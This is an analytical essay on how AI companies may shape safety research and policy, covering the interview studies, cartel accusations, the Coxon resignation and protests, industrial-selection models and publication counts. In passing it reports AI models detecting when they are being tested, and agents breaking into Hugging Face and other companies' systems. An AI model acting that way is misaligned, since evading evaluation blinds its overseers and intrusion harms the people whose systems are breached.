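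Some of the people most worried about extinction dislike the broader definition. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky said that making banks' loan software fair and stopping AI from killing everyone are different projects and should have different names. He suspected that researchers on AI bias wanted to broaden the term to end work on extinction. Nelson replied that academics had used a broad definition of safe algorithms from the start, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems.

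The dispute is partly over what "safety" means, and the definition affects who gets money and who counts as an expert. If safety mainly means making a model follow its developer's intentions, the developer's engineers are the obvious people to ask. Casper, who writes from within the safety field, finds this suspiciously convenient. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, he argues that the leading companies admit AI could cause a catastrophe but describe the problem mostly as one of technical alignment, and that the solution they propose could bring them trillions of dollars and enormous power.

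A definition can suit the companies without having come from them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worrying about badly specified machine goals years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies more likely took up an existing definition and gave it much more money and staff than competing definitions had. That would still be agenda-setting, but hard to detect from any one paper, because the authors would be studying what they had always thought important.

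### What interviews can establish

Much of this influence, if it exists, happens at dinners and in private meetings. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues tried to learn about it through 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with people close to US policy: congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They showed interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, and academic capture in 10.

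The figure of 15 is easy to misread, because agenda-setting here meant influence over what policymakers discuss, rather than what academics study. Interviewees complained, for instance, that companies like to move a debate into technical details, where they know more than anyone else. A think-tank executive said that voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy in effect set the agenda for regulation. Supporters of company involvement would count that policy as a success.

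Interviewees said that companies fund academic laboratories and that professors rely on companies for computing power. One former congressional staffer thought that companies often don't need to change anybody's mind, because they can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. The group was at FAccT, a conference that has itself taken technology companies' money.

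The staffer's remark explains how a field might shift even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose ten professors hold ten different views about AI risk, and a company gives computing power and jobs for graduates to the two whose views it likes. Ten years later, those two have trained most of the young researchers in the field, which now leans towards what the company prefers. Defending the two professors' integrity would not address this problem, because neither has said anything insincere or changed their mind.

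Interviews can identify possible channels like this one, especially where no public record exists, but they are a poor way to measure how often companies use a channel or how much difference it makes. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Excluding these employees may have made interviewees more candid, but it left no one to give the companies' account. The table of mechanisms may also have prompted interviewees to mention things they would not have thought of themselves.

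Most of the interviewees did not believe that US AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had. They define regulatory capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest. Their interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation and would probably have disagreed about which policies were against the public interest.

### How far the tobacco comparison holds

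Hiscott, who compares AI companies to tobacco companies, admits the comparison's most obvious weakness. The tobacco companies privately accepted that smoking caused cancer but paid to create public doubt about it, while the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic tell legislators and journalists that their own technology could be catastrophic. A professor with an OpenAI grant who warns about extinction is therefore not contradicting the company's public position.

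The comparison works better for companies that resist regulation by asking for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* calls this a "Deny and Delay Playbook". It criticises an article by Bommasani and colleagues, which argues for evidence-based AI policy, for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had industry affiliations. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. Evidence-based policy may still be a good idea, but readers should have been told that some of its advocates worked for companies that regulation might affect.

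Besides denying danger, the tobacco companies paid for sound research on the basic biology of cancer, which drew scientists away from studying smoking without the companies having to publish anything false. The ethics researchers similarly complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the study of present harms. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* describes an interview in which Whittaker contrasted the marginalised people whom AI already harms with the powerful people whom it might harm one day. This version of the tobacco comparison does not depend on companies denying danger, so it still applies to AI companies that announce it. However, it needs evidence that work on extinction has displaced work on present harms, because both could be growing.

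Companies that are open about catastrophic risk may not be open about everything else. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. Their interviewees also complained that developers withhold information about training data and how they build their models.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge other differences between the tobacco and technology industries. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and linking a death to smoking is much easier than showing that a recommendation algorithm has damaged democracy. Abdalla and Abdalla chose tobacco partly because it provokes a gut reaction. Colleagues had told them that peer review would protect AI research from its funders, and they wanted to remind those colleagues that medical researchers had peer review too and still learned to distrust tobacco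 money. This is a good answer to the point about peer review, but the gut reaction also comes from knowing that the tobacco companies lied, which Abdalla and Abdalla explicitly do not allege about the technology companies.

### Whether warnings serve the companies

Critics argue that warnings can be good for business, in response to the objection that AI companies announce danger instead of denying it. In Hiscott's cynical version of this argument, regulators come to believe that only the companies can handle the danger and rely on them for advice, so the industry helps to supervise itself.

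A more specific charge, that AI companies are forming a cartel, became common after Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" in September 2026. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* grants that he may have benevolent intentions, but argues that the resulting rules would protect Anthropic from newcomers. In Germany, Brühl's *Warum Open AI und Anthropic den Fortschritt abbremsen wollen* also accuses the technology bosses of building a cartel.

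Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $50 million a year on testing and security. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would have to spend all of it. The law might still be worth having, but the larger company would have a commercial reason to support it in addition to any concern about safety.

Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, made this case to Tom's Hardware in late 2026. He said many of the views he was questioning were "very genuinely held", but pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending huge sums while cheaper models caught up, and that they lacked strong protection from competitors. He feared that governments would let them form "a safety cartel" and decide for themselves what risks were acceptable. Von Thun supports regulation, such as the European Union's requirements for testing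 and incident reports, but objects to leaving the companies in charge of it.

Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, also thinks the companies have real concerns about safety. But she found it "very suspicious timing" that they called for a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices. The call also came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is another possible explanation for the timing. Both events could have influenced the executives, and the timing alone can't show which mattered more.

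The 2024 interviews give only limited support to the cartel theory. Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One thought that developers were not yet trying to keep rivals out, because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted so many users. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. This may still be true of small start-ups, but high costs have not kept out the Chinese developers whom von Thun and Loke had in mind.

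A company could also want weak rules for itself and strict ones for its rivals. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may ask governments to write their existing practices into law, so that they have little more to spend while competitors have to catch up. One useful test of a company's proposal is whether it would require the company to do anything expensive that it does not already do. If it would, the proposal is better evidence of concern about safety, though even an expensive rule can benefit the company if it costs competitors more.

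People who accuse AI companies of acting like a cartel can have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of regulatory capture, citing statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among others. An investor in AI start-ups may gain if lawmakers come to see every safety rule as an attempt by the largest companies to limit competition.

Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that company leaders had the same fears before they had companies. This is a strong argument against the view that those leaders invented the danger, but it does not address von Thun's concern. He accepts that the fears are sincere and worries about which policies sincere people come to favour once they have a company to protect.

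Conflicts of interest matter most to academics when company researchers warn about something their competitors sell. An OpenAI paper on the dangers of open-weight models may be entirely correct, but OpenAI researchers have a conflict of interest, so readers should look for support from people without one. That support exists on some points. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that the harms of publicly available models with their refusals removed outweigh the benefits to security researchers. She did not say that governments should restrict all open-weight models, which would be a much larger step and the one from which OpenAI and Anthropic would gain the most.

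## The case within AI safety for keeping away from the developers

Some people who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic think that safety researchers help companies build a dangerous technology, make the companies look respectable while they do it, and gradually lose their own sense of alarm. This worries them more than the possibility that companies distort academic research, which is the concern of critics of industry money.

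### How safety work might do harm

In 2024 Remmelt Ellen made this case in a forum post, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. He expects a technical safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic to do more harm than good.

His most sweeping premise is that these researchers cannot catch up, because they look for general ways to contain a model while other engineers keep making it more complex and connecting it to more of the outside world. If he is right, university safety labs are wasting their time too, so this is a reason to give up all technical safety research. Company researchers do admit to being a long way behind, though the problem may still be solvable. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the field had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher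 resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

Ellen also argues that safety work is hard to separate from product development. A method that gets a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a study of a dangerous ability may show colleagues how to build it. This applies no matter who employs the researcher, since a professor who has never taken a company's money may publish a method that every developer uses within a year. Whether that is harmful overall depends on how much it speeds up the companies and how much it reduces the danger, and Ellen doesn't try to measure either.

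He adds that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. The commentator Liron Shapira made a similar complaint about Anthropic in a debate quoted in Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). He agreed that its employees were sincerely worried, but said that by building AI they made it "okay for anybody to build AI". A university that gives company safety researchers a prominent place at its workshop may add to this effect, whatever they say there.

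Ellen's evidence that company life softens people's views is weak. He mentions a safety researcher who offered to read his long outline of the problem and never got back to him. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which suggests the opposite, at least about how dangerous employees think AI is. But employees could stay frightened of the technology and still grow comfortable with building it. David Krueger, a Montreal professor, thinks some Anthropic staff have "really drunk the Kool-Aid", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

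One person who replied to Ellen's post asked what difference it would make if worried researchers stayed away. They argued that somebody less skilled and less worried would take each job, and that the company would still advertise its commitment to safety. It would also lose the people who kept telling their colleagues that AI could kill everyone, and they argued that an organisation's beliefs tend to follow what its members keep saying. Ellen's answer to this kind of objection is that people should decide as a community. If the whole AI safety community stopped recommending these jobs, the companies would lose its endorsement as well as its recruits, and he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join them. This would require nearly everyone to refuse. If only half of the worried researchers did, the companies could still point to the other half, and would have fewer critics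 on the staff.

Ellen also complained that he knew of no researcher who had blown the whistle on a developer. The same person replied that systems were not dangerous enough yet, and that when someone really was risking everybody's life, employees would give up their jobs to say so.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 looked like an early case of this. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He resigned with a long post in which he accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

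Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He thought that Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed no rival would be as responsible, so they felt they had to be first. In Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners", and that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. Meanwhile, AI models had become harder to monitor because they could detect when someone was testing them.

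He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. His case for leaving therefore rests on a prediction about the effects of competition, not on hidden wrongdoing. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, a rival, but he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic.

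Ellen's most controversial claim is that even safety researchers should leave AI developers. Coxon's resignation doesn't test this claim, because he worked on training models. Anthropic presumably lost someone who was making its systems more powerful, and many people who want safety researchers to stay would be glad to see him go.

### The break with Anthropic

Nine or ten days after Coxon's post, dozens of protesters marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. They urged employees of both companies to quit and push for international limits on AI, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

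For most of its five years, Anthropic had counted the AI safety community among its closest allies. Its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly, and most of its early employees came from that community. But some prominent members turned against Anthropic in the run-up to its stock market debut. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and helped to found Guidelight AI Standards, a group that draws up safety benchmarks for the industry. Adler said Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew, though he didn't say how many, thought it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

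On 18 November, the day before the debut, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement. It opens with the claim that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses Anthropic of trading on its reputation while weakening its commitments. More than 1,000 people have signed, but the list is a poor guide to opinion in the AI safety community. The signatories include Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival company xAI, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the Center for AI Safety complains that AI safety organisations have criticised Anthropic fairly little, partly for fear of losing money or jobs.

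On 19 November, former OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, including Coxon, joined a rally outside Anthropic's headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems without human involvement. "At this point, the companies are the problem," Coxon said. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, also attended. When he debated Shapira the year before, he thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, though he wished nobody was building superintelligence.

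Nolan put the crowd at more than 100. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, citing a Guardian report, gives a figure of about three dozen by 11:00. The crowd may have grown after that, since a separate group, Stop AI, began blocking the entrance at noon. Police arrested four Stop AI members, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

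Anthropic told Fortune that it had "sought to create a race to the top on safety", Amodei's strategy of getting rivals to copy the company's precautions. Rivals have little reason to copy a company that has fallen far behind, so the strategy requires Anthropic to keep building the systems that Ellen and Coxon want nobody to build.

*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a 2025 forum post, takes this objection furthest. It claims that founding a "safety-first" competitor sped up AI development so much that none of Anthropic's later actions could make up for it. The post is openly one-sided, and nobody can check the claim directly, because it depends on how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

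In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying. Calvin cited the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the end of its pledge to pause. Amodei answered with decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists could be accurate, since Anthropic may be more careful than its rivals and still be making all of them go faster. Its sacrifices therefore show that it is sincere, but they don't refute Ellen's objection.

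### Pressure from inside and outside

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their careers, told Ellen it disagreed with him. It thinks a job at one of these companies can be the best step for some of its readers, even if the job has nothing to do with safety.

It doesn't want those employees to keep quiet, though. Rob Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, argued in late 2026 that staff should object "loudly and clearly", and sometimes quit and speak in public, while journalists, experts and campaigners apply pressure from outside. He thinks this has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort involved. He says that many employees want to do the right thing, and that companies fear they will find it harder to keep and hire good people if their staff decide they are working for the bad guys.

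Staff can't object to plans they haven't heard of. Wiblin's main example is a federal AI bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated privately. Under the draft, the federal government could stop a company from training a model only if the Commerce Secretary proved an imminent risk to a court in Washington. The bill would also have overridden much of existing state law on AI. After the text leaked and critics attacked it online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about the states. Wiblin says that even with the changes Anthropic has described, a state could not halt a model. He urges employees to keep pressing, but the leak and the public criticism seem to have led Anthropic to start changing the bill.

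Employees also have a lot to lose. Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares and could sell at most 10% of them on the first day of trading, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over safety, founders and employees might join forces against the trust that is supposed to protect the company's mission. Objecting can also get people fired, or at least appear to. OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, while one of them blamed their commitment to safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

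The companies may also need their staff less in the future. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. If AI systems take over the research as well, threatening to resign will give employees less influence, so those who mean to use this power have a reason to use it soon.

### What leaving and objecting have achieved

Coxon's resignation has probably drawn the most attention so far. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had roughly one million. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a British Labour MP had proposed banning "out-of-control" model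 development.

It is harder to say what changed as a result. Within days, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, but AI models had been breaking into other companies' systems all summer, which already gave him reason enough. In November Coxon was still asking for a ban. The next person to resign can't count on a similar audience, either. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon benefited from public anger about data centres, and perhaps from a cascade in which people found the claim more plausible because they kept seeing it. He points out that this could happen with a true warning or a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't show that Coxon is right.

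The best evidence for objecting from inside is a July 2026 letter in which employees of several frontier developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Lichtenberg says more than 1,100 people signed it, while Nolan says more than 1,300 did. OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training, and Nolan says they did so partly in response to the letter.

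That is a more concrete result than Coxon's, but the letter was hardly a revolt, since the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and they were asking the government for help. The companies were also investigating unauthorised actions by their models, and might have paused without the letter. By 28 August OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

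The evidence can't show that either route works better, because there is only one case of each and both have other explanations. It does suggest that the two routes help each other. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Marks and another safety researcher, Joe Benton, also supported his account. Lichtenberg cites this backing as one of the differences between this episode and earlier resignations. If all three had followed Ellen's advice, Coxon would have had no colleagues inside the company to confirm what he said. A university researcher who refused to deal with anyone at Anthropic would also cut off some of the company's most useful critics.

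### Common ground with the ethics community

Many ethics researchers also want more distance from the companies, and they distrust Anthropic's reputation as much as Adler does. When Anthropic dropped in February its pledge to pause, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was giving up a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. But she also thought that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to ordinary harms such as chatbot errors, as quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Coxon, by contrast, thinks Anthropic's staff are right to fear catastrophe but are still building the technology they fear.

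The two groups also mean different things by distance. Suppose a professor takes no company money and publishes a better way to make models follow instructions. The ethics critics would not question her independence, but Ellen would say the professor had helped the companies. If the professor instead took a Google grant to study bias in loan software, the ethics critics would ask whether the money had influenced her choice of topic. Ellen would have less reason to worry, because the work would do little to make AI more powerful.

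Campaigners divide along similar lines. The protesters in San Francisco demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, while those outside the Nasdaq in New York talked about jobs, pensions and "tech oligarchs", according to Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*. That ban would leave today's chatbots much as they are, and companies could still automate their research if pensions were better protected.

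People who fear catastrophe may fare badly in an alliance with other opponents of AI. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls their concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, where environmental and labour groups have more supporters and bigger lobbies. It also quotes Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, who accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development". Adler and Coxon might agree with that criticism but would want a different campaign.

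Ellen comes closer than most to joining the two causes. He urges company employees to expose the copying of personal and copyrighted data, the exploitation of gig workers and the use of untested AI in hospitals and schools, even if they fear extinction most. Evidence of these harms could support lawsuits now, and he thinks lawsuits could restrain the companies before they become too powerful to stop. An ethics researcher could help with that without believing that AI will cause human extinction.

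## Which questions are studied when companies take part

Companies can influence which questions are studied by supporting researchers who already agree with them, much as the former congressional staffer described in US policy. Some philosophers of science call this "industrial selection".

### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this process with a medical disaster. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Such heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so the drugs seemed likely to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, was cautious about it, and his group judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular heartbeats went away, which took days or weeks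 instead of years and cost far less.

The drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. The companies arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how American regulators should evaluate the drugs, and they cancelled Winkle's contracts after he noticed a potentially deadly side effect. During the 1980s, even researchers without company money came to rely on the quicker measure. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

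Morganroth held the same views before any company paid him, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner argue that corruption was not the main cause. Researchers used different methods, the profession rewarded the most productive of them, and the companies could choose whom to fund.

Holman and Bruner simulated a field of 20 researchers whom money could not sway, to rule out the objection that money must have swayed researchers without their noticing. The simulated researchers compare a drug that works 45% of the time with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Each measures success a little differently, so some of them see the drug as better than it is. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials, shares the results with colleagues and revises their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating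 a probability on new evidence. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of the trials run by everyone the newcomer could copy.

The company then funds anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough, for example by showing that it works more than 48% of the time. The money only pays for extra trials. Even small amounts made the simulated field much less likely to settle on the right answer. The money had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company could not select researchers by method.

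A made-up example shows how the same process could affect research on AI, even if every paper is sound and no researcher changes topic. Suppose 100 researchers study the harms of AI. Forty test models before release, sixty study what happens to users afterwards, and each writes five papers a year. A company prefers the testing, and its money allows each tester to write ten. The testers now produce 400 of the field's 700 papers, or 57%. If students pick supervisors in proportion to the number of papers they write, 57 of the next 100 researchers will be testers. If the company keeps funding testers, the number will rise to 73 in the following generation and 84 in the one after that.

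Public money can make this worse. Suppose a government funder pays for another 200 papers a year and gives the money to whoever publishes most. The money would go to the forty original testers, who would then write 600 of 900 papers, or 67%. If the funder ignored papers the company had paid for, it would see all 100 researchers as equally productive and might divide the money evenly. The testers' share of papers would then be 53%. Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in their simulations, though they expect that scientists might resist a rule that disregards some of their work.

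The model assumes that company money makes researchers more productive. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby which found that academics with industry funding publish more, but companies may pick people who were already productive. The model also concerns a single question with a right answer. Students probably inherit topics from their supervisors as readily as methods, but nobody knows the right mix of topics, so it is harder to tell when a field has the wrong one. The example also assumed that the company preferred testing, so applying the model to AI requires evidence about what companies fund and publish.

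### Evidence from social media research

Researchers have measured a difference of this kind in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that 49% of the published research it examined had ties to industry. In three of its five topics (mental health, social networks and political behaviour), the share of papers with industry ties was about what would be expected if ties were unrelated to topic. Industry ties were unusually common in work on the sharing of misinformation and unusually rare in work on platform dynamics, where researchers would be most likely to find harms that the product causes.

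*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests that a company might like misinformation research because much of it tests "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false headlines. The nudges may work, but this research treats users, rather than the platform's design, as the problem. Oil companies similarly sponsored work on personal carbon footprints.

The pattern fits industrial selection, but it could also arise because researchers who suspect that a platform is harmful refuse its money. The companies' share of research on that topic would then be low even if they had discouraged nobody.

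### What AI companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They kept about half of these after searching titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "oversight". A language model then picked out 1,178 papers that were about safety or reliability and sorted each into one of eight categories.

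Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked for OpenAI, they credited the company with half the paper and half its citations. They counted an author with posts at both a company and a university for only one of them, so the method misses some of the closest ties between companies and universities.

The table that describes the dataset is confusing because its "All Generative AI" row leaves out the 1,178 safety papers, which have a separate row. The "All Generative AI" row lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers, which add up to 8,261 instead of 9,439. With the safety papers included, the universities had 6,899 papers and the companies 2,540, before any division of credit.

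After the division, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the university papers. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. The true gap is probably wider, because the data omit the roughly 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions.

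Company safety research concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing and evaluation. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies study models in the laboratory and neglect what happens once people use them.

The categories exaggerate this somewhat. Strauss and colleagues defined alignment as work done before deployment, but they included papers on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users, which people encounter in finished products. They also had two language models examine the testing papers from companies and universities. Only about 15% to 35% of the papers dealt substantially with systems in use, and the proportions were roughly the same for both groups.

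Few generative AI papers from either companies or universities mention high-stakes uses. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation and several other risks in deployment, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These are shares of all generative AI research, including work unrelated to safety, so they do not mean that companies devote only 4% of their safety research to these subjects.

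The gap between 4% and 6% is small, but there are larger differences between subjects. Each rate below is the count for a subject divided by the total number of papers in the group.

| Subject of the words found | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
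| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and sycophancy | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and about misinformation at roughly a third of it. Commercial interest would explain both differences, since customers complain when a chatbot invents facts, while a study of how well it writes propaganda mostly embarrasses the company that made it. The gap in medicine has a more innocent explanation, because many universities have hospitals and doctors nearby. The two groups hardly differed on persuasion and audits, where a company might have most to hide. But the numbers are tiny, with the companies' rate for behaviour based on six papers, and a keyword search will miss any paper that uses other words.

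Strauss and colleagues want companies to open their records of deployed systems to outside researchers, and the gaps they report support that proposal. In the companies' favour, safety and reliability made up about one in six of their papers in the same data, compared with one in eight of the universities'.

### Topics at the main conferences

A July 2026 count covers far more universities. It includes every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety, a category that excludes fairness and ordinary reliability. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with the steepest increase between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%.

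The people who made the count also looked for links to listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Google DeepMind's staff appeared on 107 safety papers in all. They led 42 of these and joined work led by somebody else on the other 65. OpenAI's staff appeared on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Even if no paper had authors from more than one of the three companies, together they would have had authors on only about a tenth of the safety papers.

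Most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from outside the listed organisations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did. The search will have missed some links because it covered only the opening pages and the start of the acknowledgements, and it could not detect companies missing from the list. Still, it seems unlikely that a few companies directly produce or pay for most of this research. If they steer it, they do so mainly by example, or by providing mentors and model access that authors may not mention.

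The table below compares these topics with those in an earlier study of the companies alone. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It counted papers that were on a company's website or whose first author worked at the company. The categories match only roughly, and some of the conference papers are by the companies.

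| Topic | Company papers, from Delaney and colleagues | Conference safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness | 13% | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% | 2% |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 0% | 2% |
| Control of untrusted AI | 0% | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal numbers mean. Control research develops ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it has harmful aims. Model organisms are AI systems that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. The companies published relatively more on tests for dangerous abilities. Otherwise, the most common topics were much the same for the companies and the conferences, and topics that the companies neglected were also rare at the conferences.

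Delaney and colleagues attributed the companies' choices to three incentives. Safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Work on human feedback offers two of these benefits, because it makes chatbots less likely to insult users and more likely to answer them helpfully. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to take up three neglected topics: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. They suggested that governments, charities and universities might have to support these instead.

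That forecast has proved inaccurate for model organisms. Anthropic has since published several pieces of work on them, much of it on its own alignment blog, where a count of conference papers will miss it. Delaney and colleagues did not include the values of company staff in their analysis, though they noted that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. People who took their jobs because they feared deceptive AI may study deception even when the research doesn't increase sales.

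The forecast looks better for the other two topics, but few researchers outside the companies study them either. Only 45 of the 2,328 conference papers are about interactions between AI systems. If universities neglect the same questions, the companies' commercial incentives cannot fully explain the neglect.

### Citations and the retreat from conferences

Company papers are cited disproportionately often, both in the work that Strauss and colleagues studied and across AI research more broadly. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences and identified those that acknowledged company funding. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. The literature review in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes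 other studies that found company papers, and joint papers with universities, among the most cited and at the centre of the citation network.

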